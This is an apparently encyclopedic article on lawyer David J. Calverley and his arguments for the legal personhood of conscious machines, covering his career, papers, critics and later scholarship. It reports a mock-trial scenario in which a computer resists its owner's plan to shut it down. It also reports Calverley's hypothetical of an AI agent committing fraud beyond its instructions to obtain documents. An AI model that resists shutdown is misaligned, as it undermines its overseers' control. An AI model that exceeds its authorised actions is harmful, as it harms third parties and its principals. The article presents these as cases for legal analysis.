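# David J. Calverley: lawyer and writer on legal personhood for machines

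## Legal training, private practice and the Arizona State University affiliation

David J. Calverley is an American lawyer who has written about whether a conscious machine could be a legal person. He took up the subject in 2003, after apparently spending a quarter of a century in private practice, and wrote about it in conference papers, journal articles and finally a master's thesis at Arizona State University. He asks what a machine would have to be capable of before the law should treat it as having its own rights and duties. Until then it remains property, and its maker or owner is responsible for what it does.

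Lawyers use the word "person" more widely than other people do. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as holding rights and duties. Most legal systems recognise natural persons, who qualify simply by being human, and juridical persons, which are non-human entities to which the law gives certain rights and duties. A business corporation, for example, is a juridical person that can own a factory, sign a lease and sue a supplier in its own name. Calverley (2011), in *Analytic Functionalism as a Foundation for the Contention that a Non-Biological Machine*, gives the classical test in similar terms: a legal person benefits from rights, can own property, and can sue or be sued.

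He adds that even a mountain might be a legal person for some limited purpose, a suggestion he takes from the legal scholar Christopher Stone. On one old view, which he traces to a 1909 book by John Chipman Gray, a legal person without intelligence or will is only a fiction that judges adopt to meet a particular need. Legal positivists, who hold that legal rights are whatever the law declares them to be, go further and require no minimum level of intelligence. For them, anything to which the law has granted a right is a person. The example of the corporation therefore answers the objection that only humans can be legal persons. It is less helpful in deciding whether a machine could deserve that status, because companies are not granted personhood in recognition of their minds.

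A moral person, by contrast, is an entity whose interests or worth others must take into account, whatever the law says. An entity can be one kind of person without being the other. Roman law classed slaves as property, yet a slave had the same moral claims as any other human being. Calverley argues for each kind of personhood separately. In a 2005 paper in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness*, he prefers to keep "human" for members of *Homo sapiens* and to use "person" for conscious beings of any species, while conceding that the distinction needs much more theoretical work. (AISB is the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour.) A corporation would not be a person in that sense, although it is one in law.

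Machine consciousness is the name of a research field, and Calverley also uses the phrase for what the field hopes to build, as in "a machine consciousness". Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance, who chaired the 2005 symposium, write in the opening chapter of the AISB volume that researchers want to create artefacts with the mental characteristics people associate with consciousness, such as awareness, emotion, experience and imagination, and to model those characteristics in robots and other embodied systems.

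Weak machine consciousness only models conscious states, while strong machine consciousness tries to produce a system that has experiences of its own. Many in the field set aside the question of how anyone could be certain that a machine has experiences. They will count themselves successful if they build a system that does the kinds of things for which a human needs consciousness. Courts are in a comparable position, since they also have to infer someone's state of mind from what that person did.

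### Thirty years of practice

On 10 December 2006, Calverley spoke in Melbourne Beach, Florida, at a colloquium of the Terasem Movement, an organisation interested in the legal standing of future human-like minds. The introductory note to the printed lecture, Calverley (2007), describes him as a "private practice attorney and biotechnology enthusiast". The three-sentence speaker's biography at the end is the fullest account of his legal career.

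According to the biography in Calverley (2007), he graduated from Columbia's law school and had been in private practice for 30 years. Most of his experience was in complex litigation, meaning large suits with many parties or heavy technical evidence. He had represented many clients in environmental law, had also acted for clients in agricultural biotechnology, and had taken part in several biotechnology ventures.

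Counting back 30 years from the 2006 lecture suggests that Calverley began practicing in about 1976, presumably soon after his law degree. The date is a rough estimate, because 30 is a round number and the biography gives no years. The biography also doesn't name a firm or a case, and "many in the environmental law field" could mean companies facing pollution claims, landowners or campaigners. Speakers usually supply such notes themselves, so the biography is best read as Calverley's own account of his career. It is good evidence of how he presented himself to an audience in 2006, but weaker evidence for details that nobody else has confirmed.

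The biography does not connect the legal practice with the interest in machines. Environmental law is a plausible link, because American lawyers in that field had already argued about giving legal standing, the right to bring a case, to things that are not human. The Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas had suggested that environmental law might usefully grant standing to inanimate objects, as Gene Natale (2007) recounts in the journal that printed Calverley's lecture. Stone's argument, which Calverley cites in the thesis, belongs to the same debate. A litigator with an environmental practice would probably have known it.

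In the lecture, Calverley recalls that the patent office refused a patent on a chimera, an organism with cells from genetically distinct sources, because nobody can patent human life. He expects a similar objection to arise one day over artificial intelligence. As an attorney for biotechnology companies, he would have had professional reasons to follow such a case. His practice may have led him to the subject, but that is a guess.

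### The research fellowship

By April 2005 Calverley had an academic affiliation as well as a legal practice. His paper in the AISB volume, on how to determine the legal status of a conscious machine, lists him as "David J. Calverley J.D.", Research Fellow at the Center for Law, Science and Technology, Arizona State University, in Tempe. The J.D. (Juris Doctor) is the standard American law degree, so the byline is evidence of his legal training that predates the Terasem biography by more than a year. It does not name his law school.

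The centre, whose full name was the Center for the Study of Law, Science, and Technology, was part of the university's law college. The Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the state's universities, founded it in 1984. The chapter *College of Law* in Arizona State University's own 2006–2007 catalogue describes it as the oldest and largest multidisciplinary research centre on the intersection of law and science. According to the chapter, the centre trained law students to handle the legal consequences of new technologies and brought legal scholars together with scientists. It held a yearly conference on genetics and the law, ran a visiting speaker series, and published the journal *Jurimetrics* jointly with a section of the American Bar Association. Students could specialise in biotechnology, environmental law, health care law or intellectual property, and in one clinic they evaluated inventions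 by the university's researchers and filed patent documents.

Gary Marchant, a lawyer with a doctorate in genetics, became executive director of the ASU law center in 2001, according to ASU News' *ASU law center commemorates 25th anniversary*. In 2005, a few months after Calverley's symposium paper, the Flinn Foundation's *Geneticist lawyer welcomes new class of biotech law students to ASU* described Marchant as the head of a new master's programme for lawyers in biotechnology and genomics. ASU News describes the programme as the first of its kind in the United States.

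The centre's specialisations included environmental law and biotechnology, the two fields of Calverley's practice that the Terasem biography singles out. According to ASU News, it was also among the first law school centres to teach neuroscience and law. Calverley's 2005 paper draws much of its account of legal responsibility from Stephen Morse and Michael Gazzaniga, who both contributed to a conference on that subject. These shared interests make his fellowship easy to understand, but it is unclear how he obtained it, what its duties were or whether it was paid.

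A fellow of the centre at Arizona State could also be a professor, since the university's catalogue counts 29 members of the law faculty as "center fellows". Calverley was apparently not one of them. The same chapter lists the law college's teachers by surname, including visiting and clinical staff, and his name is absent. The list has no heading for research fellows and covers an academic year that began more than a year after the symposium, so it cannot settle what his position was in April 2005. But the Terasem biography also suggests that he was not on the faculty. It describes him as an attorney in private practice and mentions no university post, although an academic title would have been worth mentioning to that audience. Together, the sources describe a practising lawyer with a research affiliation rather than a law professor who had once practised.

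### A second affiliation in 2006

A database record for Calverley's December 2006 article in *Connection Science* gives the law centre's full name and adds a "SoLS" graduate program. "SoLS" almost certainly stands for the School of Life Sciences, which Arizona State organised in 2003. ASU News' *Biology & Society* shortens the school's name to SOLS, and Calverley completed a master's degree in biology at the university in 2011.

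Law was part of the work of Arizona State's School of Life Sciences, which housed a Center for Biology and Society. The centre drew on law, philosophy and political science as well as the life sciences, and it offered a concentration in bioethics, policy and law. The philosopher Joan McGregor, who later sat on Calverley's thesis committee, headed that programme. ASU News lists the law centre among the groups the biology centre worked with. Marchant's *Curriculum Vitae* shows that he was a professor in the school from July 2004 while also directing the law centre.

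The 2006 record most likely means that Calverley had become a graduate student in the life sciences while keeping his tie to the law centre. If the Terasem note of the same month is accurate, he had not given up the law. A graduate programme in a list of affiliations does not by itself prove that someone is a student, but his later degree makes it probable. No source gives the date of his enrolment or his initial course of study.

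Calverley's bylines list him at the law centre in April 2005 and December 2006. The fellowship's start and end dates remain unknown. The centre changed its name to the Center for Law, Science & Innovation in January 2010, a year before he finished the thesis.

Other writers on the subject still thought of him as a practitioner. Natale, in the third quarter of 2007, calls him an attorney of Scottsdale, Arizona, a city that borders Tempe, and does not mention the university. This description is not entirely independent of the Terasem biography, which the same journal had printed two issues earlier, but the biography gives no city, so Natale must have had another source for Scottsdale. Natale also dates a remark of Calverley's about androids and property to 2005, although the footnote cites the *Connection Science* article of December 2006. An earlier conference version might explain the difference.

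Natale also gives some idea of how much other legal writing there was on Calverley's subject. A 2007 search of the legal database Westlaw found 999 law review articles that referred to artificial intelligence, 46 of them from that year. Those figures include every article containing the phrase, and only some can have dealt with the rights of machines.

Calverley's decades in court are much less well documented. No bar record, court opinion or law-firm page has been found that is definitely about the same David Calverley. His firms, his cases, the year of his degree and the states that admitted him to practice are therefore unknown, though a thorough search of bar and court archives might identify them.

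## The route to machine consciousness, 2003 to 2005

Calverley's first known work on the legal status of machines is "Imagining rights for an artificial intelligence", an unpublished paper from his talk at the TransVision conference at Yale University in June 2003. "Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence Design" followed in 2004, taking up four pages in a volume edited by Smit, Wallach and Lasker. His next paper appeared in the proceedings of an April 2005 symposium in Hatfield, England, for researchers who hoped to build conscious machines. This order of events comes from the reference list of the 2011 thesis.

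No first-person account of his motive has turned up. The closest is Calverley's remark in the Terasem lecture that people often accuse him of taking on intractable subjects, which describes his temperament more than his reason.

### From Yale to Hatfield

TransVision 2003 had the theme "The Adaptable Human Body". According to the World Transhumanist Association's *Last chance to register for Transvision 2003* (2003), it was the first conference in the series that the association had sponsored in North America. A Yale bioethics working group on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and transhumanism co-sponsored the conference. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and most of the scheduled talks were about changes to human beings, such as life extension, genetic engineering and brain implants, so a paper on the rights of machines was slightly off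 the theme.

In April, Hughes (2003) posted the programme, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*, which lists what is presumably the same talk by Calverley under another title, "Imagining an Artificial Intelligence as a Legal Entity". In the two-sentence abstract, Calverley predicts that artificial intelligences will strain the legal system and its concept of rights even before they exist, and offers the beginnings of a framework for the debate. He used almost the same words to describe the Terasem lecture in 2006.

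Hughes also prints a two-sentence biographical note. It gives the same law school and long private practice as the later Terasem biography, but mentions no university post. Calverley's fellowship at Arizona State probably began between April 2003 and April 2005, although such a short note could easily have omitted it.

Wendell Wallach, a computer consultant who was writing a book on robot morals, was on the same programme and later co-edited the 2004 volume. That volume also contained a paper by Steve Torrance, who co-chaired the Hatfield symposium, and Calverley cites Torrance's paper in 2005. The sources document that these people shared a programme and a table of contents, but not that Wallach introduced Calverley to Torrance or that Torrance brought him to the symposium. Calverley may have answered open calls for papers.

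Other lawyers had begun to consider the question by then. In *Man and the Machines*, Soskis (2004) describes a mock trial at the International Bar Association's 2003 convention in San Francisco. The attorney Martine Rothblatt represented a fictional computer that had discovered its owner's plan to shut it down and had e-mailed lawyers for help. Opposing counsel replied that the computer had shown only an ability to simulate consciousness. A jury drawn from the audience sided overwhelmingly with the computer, but the judge set the verdict aside and recommended leaving the issue to an imaginary legislature.

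Soskis also reports Christopher Stone's view that the legal profession generally lacked interest because rights have usually come when courts had real cases to decide, and nobody had yet built a machine that could bring one. Calverley wanted to start earlier so that designers would know what they had to prove.

### The fear that ethics would stop the research

Michael LaChat, of the Methodist Theological School in Ohio, had published an objection to the whole enterprise in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* considers what experimenters might do to the artificial intelligence, whereas earlier writers had mostly considered its effects on society. LaChat believes a machine with a personality is possible in principle, and compares its makers to doctors who experiment on human subjects. The first rule for such doctors is to do no harm, which he ranks above any duty to do good.

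LaChat thinks that only trial and error could settle whether a machine needs emotions and an awareness of its body to become a person. But giving a machine the capacity for pain would seem to involve causing it pain, so researchers might have to hurt it to find out. He concludes that an experiment intended to produce a self-aware, communicating person is "prima facie immoral", meaning wrong unless some stronger consideration justifies it. A reader replied in the magazine's *Letters* pages with an outline of *Frankenstein*, whose creature is intelligent, lonely and aware of death, and pointed out arguments in the novel that LaChat had left out.

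Calverley treats the objection mainly as a threat to the research. In the AISB paper he expects a machine consciousness to develop in stages, either through learning or as its makers add modules for sentience, pain sensing, and language. At some intermediate stage it might have a claim like those people already make for animals and fetuses. Designers aiming for human equivalence would then arguably have to follow rules like those restricting experiments on people and higher primates.

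The classical theory of natural rights would let them exploit the machine as property, as long as they could keep it under control. A more modern, individualist version might give the machine rights simply because it existed, which brings the argument back to LaChat. Calverley cites the 2003 talk for this point and the 2004 paper for a warning that, without much more work on the ethics, opponents might end the research on moral grounds before anyone could test it. These two citations are the best available evidence of what the earlier papers contained.

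He never says why LaChat is wrong. If making an artificial person would harm that person, it would be right to end the research early, and more study of the ethics might only confirm this. The symposium's chairs, Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance, try to answer a similar warning from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that any conscious creature may suffer greatly, so perhaps nobody should start making artificial ones. The chairs reply in their AISB overview that children will probably suffer too, and nobody thinks it wrong to have children for that reason. They concede that artificial minds may differ from children in profound and unpredictable ways. This weakens the comparison a good deal, because parents have some idea of what a human life is like.

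### Why the argument starts with neuroscience

Calverley draws his main argument of 2005 from the legal scholar Stephen Morse and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. Morse holds that human action is unlike anything else in nature because people act for reasons, which come from their desires and beliefs. He says that only persons have what philosophers call practical reason, the ability to deliberate about what to do and act on the result. Gazzaniga and a co-author, Steven, agree that the law treats people as acting for reasons, whereas neuroscientists see the brain as a rule-based device that works automatically. They say that neuroscientists will never find responsibility in the brain, because people ascribe it to one another under the rules of a society.

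Calverley chose Morse and Gazzaniga partly for their influence. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had commissioned their conference papers, and in September 2004 Morse had presented his ideas to the President's Council on Bioethics, of which Gazzaniga was a member. Calverley thought that they could sway deliberations "at the highest level of government", and that their approach biased the debate against anyone who explains the mind in purely physical terms. He remarked twice that the way a question is framed tends to determine the answer. He himself asked what would have to happen before people were obliged to reconsider the relevance of law to their position in the world.

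Gazzaniga's view leaves more room for machine responsibility than Calverley suggests. If responsibility is a status that people confer, and no brain scan could detect it, then a lack of neurons cannot by itself disqualify a machine. A machine would still have to meet Morse's requirement that a responsible agent act for reasons, which Calverley accepts. He finds the same assumption in both main theories of law. Natural lawyers tie law to morality, while positivists trace it to a ruler's will or social convention, but both assume that the people subject to a rule can think about it and act accordingly. Calverley asks whether a machine could do the same.

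### The stolen document

Engineers were already describing some software as "autonomous", so Calverley has to say which kind of autonomy matters in law. He takes three meanings from a 2003 book chapter by Hexmoor, Castelfranchi and Falcone:

- A device is autonomous if it faithfully carries out its user's preferences.
- An agent is autonomous in relation to other agents if it negotiates with them and uses some discretion.
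- A system is autonomous if it manages its own capabilities and freedoms, including what it lets itself experience of the outside world.

Calverley thinks only a self-managing system comes close to being legally responsible. The faithful device defers to its user, and the negotiating agent weighs its options by values an operator has set. In both cases a human controls the terms on which the software acts.

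He explains self-management using the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who rejects the idea that people are responsible only if they could have acted differently. Frankfurt looks instead at how a person's desires relate to each other. Suppose that a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants to stay healthy. These are first-order desires. If she wants her desire for health to determine what she does, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt holds that persons have such volitions and animals do not. Calverley adds that she is autonomous as long as she is satisfied with the desire she acts on, and he calls this "the strong sense of autonomy". The theory suits his purpose because Frankfurt thinks that responsibility is compatible with determinism, so a machine could still be responsible even if a designer gave it its original desires.

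Calverley then compares two thefts. In one, a programmer sends a software agent onto the internet to find some documents, giving it search criteria but leaving the method to the agent. The agent either gains access to a computer by falsely claiming authorisation, or finds the documents on a site that charges a fee and manipulates another computer so that the money comes out of a stranger's bank account. The programmer's instructions had not excluded either course. Calverley thinks a court would have little difficulty ignoring the agent's "autonomy" and holding the programmer responsible for setting events in motion. It could, for instance, rely on strict products liability, which does not require proof that the supplier was careless.

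In the other case, nobody gives an order. Someone mentions wanting to read a particular document, and a conscious machine that is their friend overhears. Out of friendliness and respect for social convention, it decides to get them the document as a birthday present, and commits the same frauds to do so. The victims lose just as much as before, but the machine itself decided to act, and Calverley thinks a wish to be a good friend governed what it did. He argues that if the machine is autonomous in Frankfurt's sense, it is at least functionally equivalent to a human being when it comes to holding it responsible.

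Frankfurt requires a preference about which of one's own desires should prevail, and the birthday example does not clearly show one. Wanting the document in order to be a good friend could be an ordinary plan with a goal and a sub-goal, which the search agent also has. A more convincing example would be a machine that noticed it was inclined to steal the document and wanted its respect for other people's property to prevail.

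Drawing on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Calverley suggests that law works on second-order volitions by removing certain desires from the range of acceptable reasons for action. A machine that knew of the law against fraud could want to comply and look for an honest way to get what it wanted, or it could disregard the law as a human thief does. Like the average citizen, it would not need to know all of the law, and rules of thumb might be enough. Calverley admits that some anarchists would reject this part of the argument because they doubt that people can submit to the law and remain autonomous.

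Even if a machine passed this test, its maker could still be liable. Calverley concludes only that one could plausibly argue for shifting responsibility away from the maker, and a court could still ask whether the company had sold a dangerous product. Wallach told Soskis that corporations might promote the belief that their computers are autonomous to escape liability, and that pressure from insurance might encourage this too. Calverley does not discuss that danger in 2005.

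### From volition to experience

So far the argument has required only functional consciousness, which means behaving and processing information as a conscious being does, whether or not anything is felt. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. Calverley explains the difference with a duck: a functionally conscious duck looks, talks and walks like a duck, while a phenomenally conscious one also feels "duckie". He foresees the objection that his birthday machine might feel nothing, and answers that knowing what it is like to be something "looks a lot like" the condition of Frankfurt's person. If a machine can form a second-order volition and act on it, he asks, doesn't that imply phenomenal consciousness?

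This is the weakest step in the paper, and he supports it with little more than the question. Frankfurt describes a structure in which some desires control others. A programmer could write software that ranks its own goals and overrides some of them, without putting anything about feeling into the design. If real desires have to be felt, such software has no volitions, but then nobody could credit a machine with volitions without first knowing that it had feelings, which is what the volitions were supposed to prove.

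David Gamez, whose paper follows Calverley's in the AISB volume, gives a further reason for doubt. A "zombie" robot might mimic human behaviour perfectly and experience nothing, so behaviour is an unreliable guide to consciousness. Calverley hopes it will help that a machine consciousness can be watched more openly as it develops than a biological one. Gamez's argument also counts against this hope, because looking inside a machine helps only someone who knows which structures produce consciousness, and he argues that behavioural evidence cannot identify them. He proposes instead to rank machines by how likely they are to have experiences, based on how similar they are to humans in features such as size and processing speed.

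Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance are more hopeful. They suggest that zombies may seem possible only because the present concept of consciousness is immature, and that people who build and live with such machines may come to see that zombies are impossible. Calverley's inference might then turn out to be sound, but so far this is a prediction about how the concept will change rather than an argument.

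Calverley's conclusion about responsibility can hold without the step. Courts cannot observe a defendant's experiences either, and he later dropped the claim and settled for functional equivalence in the thesis. LaChat's objection depends more on the claim, because an experiment can hurt its subject only if the subject feels something.

### A lawyer among the engineers

The symposium took place on 12 and 13 April 2005 at the University of Hertfordshire. Of the 13 contributed papers, only Calverley's mentions law in its title; most of the others deal with robots, imagination, emotion or the body. None of the referees the chairs thank lists a law school affiliation. The paper's acceptance therefore shows that people who studied minds and machines found it worth hearing, but gives little indication of how legal scholars would have judged it.

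Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance discuss Calverley's paper in the last section of their overview, under "Ethical and legal issues", directly after Metzinger's warning. They describe it as a study of foundational questions in jurisprudence, particularly the dispute between natural and positive law, and of the responsibilities and rights that future autonomous agents might have. They add that it builds on existing discussions between cognitive scientists and lawmakers in the United States. They say he treats these questions "in some depth", though Calverley himself calls the paper "an initial attempt".

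The overview leaves out Frankfurt and the stolen document, probably the part of the paper most useful to engineers. Autonomy and responsibility are on the chairs' list of features that a conscious robot might have, but the list barely defines either word. Calverley had tried to work out what a machine would need to do to count as autonomous and responsible.

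## The case for a machine as a legal person, 2005 to 2008

In the autumn of 2005 Calverley contributed a paper, "Additional Thoughts Concerning the Legal Status of a Nonbiological Machine", to a symposium on machine ethics organised by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Of the 19 papers in the contents list (AAAI, 2005), most are about how to make a machine behave well, and only Calverley's has legal status in its title. He argues that a machine could become a legal person because it could act intentionally, but presents this as only part of a full case. The Hatfield paper of that April had covered another part, autonomy.

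"Imagining a non-biological machine as a legal person", published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2008, joins the two. In the acknowledgments, Calverley traces it to the 2005 conference papers. He must have written most of it by December 2006, because in the Terasem lecture he thanks the journal for letting him draw heavily on the paper and says he expects it to be published that spring. The three documents are best read as one argument at different stages. The 2011 thesis reuses much of the same material and fills in steps that the lecture covers only briefly.

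Calverley's argument starts from the legal distinction between "human" and "person". Corporations, for example, already count as persons although they are not human. The law also treats the people it governs as acting on beliefs and desires. He concluded that a machine that acted intentionally and governed itself could, at least in theory, be a person too.

### Humans, persons and property

The Latin word *persona* meant the mask an actor wore, and only later the human being behind it. Calverley (2007) thinks people treated the two ideas as one because until very recently they had no reason to separate them. At Hatfield he had used "human" to mean *Homo sapiens* and "person" to mean a conscious being of any species. In the lecture he keeps the first definition but now defines a person as a creation of the law. A machine can meet this new definition more easily, since a legislature can create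 a legal person but cannot make anything conscious.

Slavery is Calverley's main evidence that the law can separate being human from being a legal person, because the law denied personhood to people whom everyone knew to be human. In Somerset's case (1772), an owner had brought a slave from America to England and claimed him as property. According to Calverley's account in the thesis, the court had no doubt that the slave was human. It ruled in the slave's favor because nothing in English positive law, meaning law laid down by human authorities, allowed anyone to hold a human being as property.

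In the Dred Scott case (1857) the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Chief Justice Taney ruled that the Constitution did not protect Scott, a Black man from Missouri, because the word "person" had not included slaves when the framers wrote it. That left Scott's status to state law. Calverley calls the reasoning in the two cases "identical". Both courts accepted that each man was human and then asked what positive law provided, so they would probably have ruled differently under different law.

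The cases support the narrow point that a court can treat being human and being a legal person as separate questions, but they are poor precedents for a machine. Somerset won because the law was silent, and Calverley himself says that silence favoured freedom when the claimant was human. A machine starts out as property, so a court that found the law silent would presumably leave it with its owner. Dred Scott is also an awkward example because Taney's opinion depended largely on whether a Black American could be a citizen and sue in a federal court. Race was central to that question, although Calverley writes in the thesis that it played only a small part in legal discussions of slavery.

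If positive law determines who is a person, a legislature can also exclude machines in advance. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that state representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that artificial intelligence cannot be a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability.

Calverley thinks positive law is only part of the explanation. He was most surprised by the speed of abolition, given how much money depended on slavery, and he infers that something in society had made people willing to change. He asks whether a court may weigh such moral considerations in its decisions, and leaves the question open.

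### Belief, desire and the bridge

After separating persons from humans, Calverley uses folk psychology to explain what the law looks for in a person. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and he argues that the law relies on it too. To decide whether a killing was murder, a court asks what the defendant wanted and expected to happen, and it doesn't need a theory of the brain to do so.

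The thesis takes its detailed account of intentional action from research by Malle and Knobe (1997) on how ordinary people use the idea. Suppose a man breaks a window to get into a locked house. He has a desire to be inside and a belief that breaking the window will let him in. From these he forms an intention, which differs from a desire because he has reasoned his way to it and committed himself to acting. He must also have the skill to do what he intends and be aware of what he is doing as he does it. He breaks in intentionally only if he acts with all five elements present.

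In the lecture, Calverley illustrates the need for skill with someone who wants to fly to the moon and jumps off a bridge. He says this person has the belief and the desire, but without the skill the attempt falls outside the definition. The person could still jump intentionally, but could not intentionally fly to the moon.

Calverley sees no theoretical reason to deny that a machine could be a legal person if it could form an intention from a belief and a desire and act on it. In the thesis he reports, following Malle and Nelson (2003), that the law has no single consistent definition of intention and that some of its definitions conflict with the everyday one. He concludes that designers cannot simply copy a definition from a statute. But the same finding weakens his premise, because a legal system that often departs from folk psychology may not accept a machine just because it fits folk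 psychology's idea of intention.

Calverley also cites work by Knobe and by Nadelhoffer showing that people's moral opinion of an act affects whether they call it intentional. A jury's view of whether a machine meant to do something might then depend partly on how badly it had behaved, and he warns that designers may have to allow for this.

### The corporation as an example

Calverley admits in the thesis that asserting the point about machines "is not very convincing", so he looks to a non-human entity that the law already accepts, the corporation. American courts have justified corporate personhood in more than one way. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court relied on English precedent and a grant from George III to hold that a college's trustees could act as one body and own property. After the Civil War, courts had to decide whether corporations could use the Fourteenth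 Amendment, which protects "any person" from losing property without due process of law. They held that "person" was broad enough to cover groups of people.

Neither justification strongly supports treating a machine as a person. If a corporation is a person because it is a group of humans, a machine does not qualify. If a corporation is a person only as a convenient fiction, a machine can be one too, but only when somebody finds that convenient, regardless of what the machine can do.

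Calverley therefore turns to the philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1984 that a corporation acts intentionally in its own right and is even a moral person, not just a fiction or a collection of employees and shareholders. French's test for a moral person is whether it can act intentionally and can change its habits after learning that something it did unintentionally had good or bad results. An airline would do the latter by rewriting its maintenance rules after an accident. A machine could in principle do both without any humans inside it, so French's theory is more useful to Calverley than the courts' reasoning.

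It is also more disputed, and Calverley cites two critics in the thesis. Donaldson (1982) objects that a corporation cannot have a unified intention, and that intention alone would not make it a moral agent. The first point is less of a problem for a machine, which does not have to combine the purposes of many members. Werhane (1985) uses a computer system as her example and argues that something can appear to act intentionally without having real desires or beliefs.

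Calverley replies that someone could build the kind of system Werhane doubts, and cites a theory by John Pollock that might lead to one. But he describes the result as a "functional" agent, and Werhane's objection is that functioning as if one had desires is not enough. His better reply is that she counts only felt intentions, while ordinary people don't limit themselves to those when they judge an action. This is a claim about public opinion, but he offers no survey of what people think about machines.

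### Lawrence Solum and the impatient jury

The same difficulty had come up in the essay Calverley quotes most in the lecture, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992), which considers whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee or claim rights under the US Constitution. Solum, then a professor at Loyola Law School, called the question "only theoretical" because no existing program had abilities that would justify a court in looking into it. He wanted to ask what practical difference each philosophical argument about machine intelligence would make in a legal dispute. Calverley borrows Solum's phrase for this method, a "pragmatic Occam's razor".

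One of those arguments is John Searle's Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book in English. When Chinese writing comes in, the person looks up the characters by their shape and sends out the ones the book prescribes. People outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does. Searle concludes that a computer program likewise responds to the shapes of symbols and lacks "intentionality", by which he means the ability to process what they mean.

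In the passage Calverley quotes, Solum states the objection more simply: behaving as if you know something is not the same as really knowing it. Solum suspects that judges and juries "would be rather impatient" with such a metaphysical argument. Calverley (2007) agrees, and concludes from this that functional consciousness is enough for legal purposes. By December 2006, then, he no longer needed his Hatfield inference from volition to feeling. In the lecture, Calverley credits Solum with the sentence "Functional intentionality is probably enough". In the thesis, he presents nearly the same words as his own and comments that Solum "suggests as much".

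In his reply, Solum predicts how courts would behave, and juries can be impatient even with a good argument. This may not matter when the machine is a trustee, since the beneficiaries mainly need the money managed properly. It matters more when a machine claims rights for its own sake, because the claim may depend on whether the machine has any experiences or interests to protect. Solum warns in a footnote against moving too easily from a legal conclusion to a moral one.

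Calverley also conflates two meanings of "intentionality" that he had told his audience to keep apart. Philosophers use the word for the way a thought or sentence is about something, as a statement that Cape Canaveral is in Florida is about Cape Canaveral. In law and folk psychology it means acting on purpose. Searle's objection concerns the philosophers' meaning, but Calverley discusses Solum's reply to it as part of his case that machines could act on purpose. The two meanings are connected, because a belief has to be about something. If Searle is right, the machine has no beliefs from which to form an intention, so the folk account fails at its first step.

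The thesis adds that nobody would be convinced that a machine as simple as a thermostat believed or wanted anything, but that people who dealt every day with machines showing complex, humanlike intentions might come to believe that those machines did, whether or not the machines felt anything. This is a plausible account of how people would react, but a court could not use it to decide whether they would be right.

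### Autonomy and the owner's investment

The lecture returns to Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy. To suggest that other animals might be autonomous in Frankfurt's sense, Calverley retells the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about a dog trained to stay off the chairs. One evening the dog scratches at the front door and barks. When its owner gets up to take it for a walk, the dog runs back and jumps into the warm chair. Dennett sees this as second-order intentionality, but at most the dog wanted its owner to believe something, whereas Frankfurt asks whether an agent has wishes about its own wishes.

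Calverley then concedes that autonomy is "more problematic" than intentionality as a "knockout argument" for legal personhood, because it raises the problem of ownership. People would have made the machine, and he asks whether they could treat it as a slave and when it would begin to have a moral claim against them. He still thinks that intentionality and autonomy together would probably save a machine "from being viewed purely as property". This is a modest conclusion, since something could be more than property without being a legal person. In the 2008 article he goes further and argues that the two attributes can support legal personhood itself, at least in theory.

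Calverley expects the conflict to begin over intellectual property. He imagines a company arguing, as a Southern cotton grower might have in 1820, that it had invested in its property and depended on it for its livelihood. The machine would answer that it met the criteria for a person and so could not be property. He suggests that the law might not let anyone control a full legal person as intellectual property, just as the chimera patent was refused.

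The prediction omits a distinction that a court would probably draw between owning a machine and owning the patent on its design or the copyright in its software. A judge could free one machine and still leave the company with the right to stop anybody else from building another, or even to stop the machine from copying itself.

According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, Solum had also found refusing rights to an AI uncomfortably close to the reasoning of American slave owners, but he finally rejected the comparison.

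### Current scholarship

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes an instrumental reason for making something a legal person, that it would be useful (for example, in settling who pays for an accident), from an inherent one, that the entity deserves it. Chesterman finds neither sufficient for AI at present, and thinks that legal systems could grant personhood but should not. Chesterman rejects the comparison with corporations because people are responsible for a corporation's decisions, whereas an AI with its own legal personality could shield its makers from liability. If the AI owned nothing, holding it liable would have no practical effect. Chesterman also calls the comparison with emancipation "powerful but perilous", since it can trivialise what human beings won and overlooks the difference between feeling and simulation. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*,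 also require consciousness for human-like rights, and think that current neural networks are unlikely to have it. Calverley's functional test would allow a machine to qualify without settling whether it is conscious.

Like Calverley, other authors treat legal status and inner life as separable. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes legal personhood as a precaution that does not depend on moral personhood. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, object that writers often confuse the fictional personhood of corporations with the natural personhood of human beings. Calverley's argument is open to that criticism because it starts from corporations and ends with a machine that qualifies through its own abilities. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even an AI recognised as a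 natural person could lawfully be subject to a switch that reversibly suspended it. Calverley remarked in 2006, with companionship in mind, that one AI and 10,000 AIs might be different cases. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, reproduces an abstract by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who points out that owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and divide their business among many with little capital. One defect in a shared model could then cause harm through all of them at once.

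Later authors respond to Calverley only where they cite him, and similar arguments can come from a common source. Chesterman, for instance, cites French, and Alexander and colleagues cite Solum's 1992 essay. In *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), Hubbard proposed a test of personhood based on complex thought, a sense of self and the ability to live in a community. He wrote, three years after Calverley's article was published, that the question of a machine asking to be treated as a person had never received detailed jurisprudential analysis. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) lists Calverley's papers in its bibliography and finds that AI rights researchers have often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests.

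## The comparison with animals and the 2011 master's thesis

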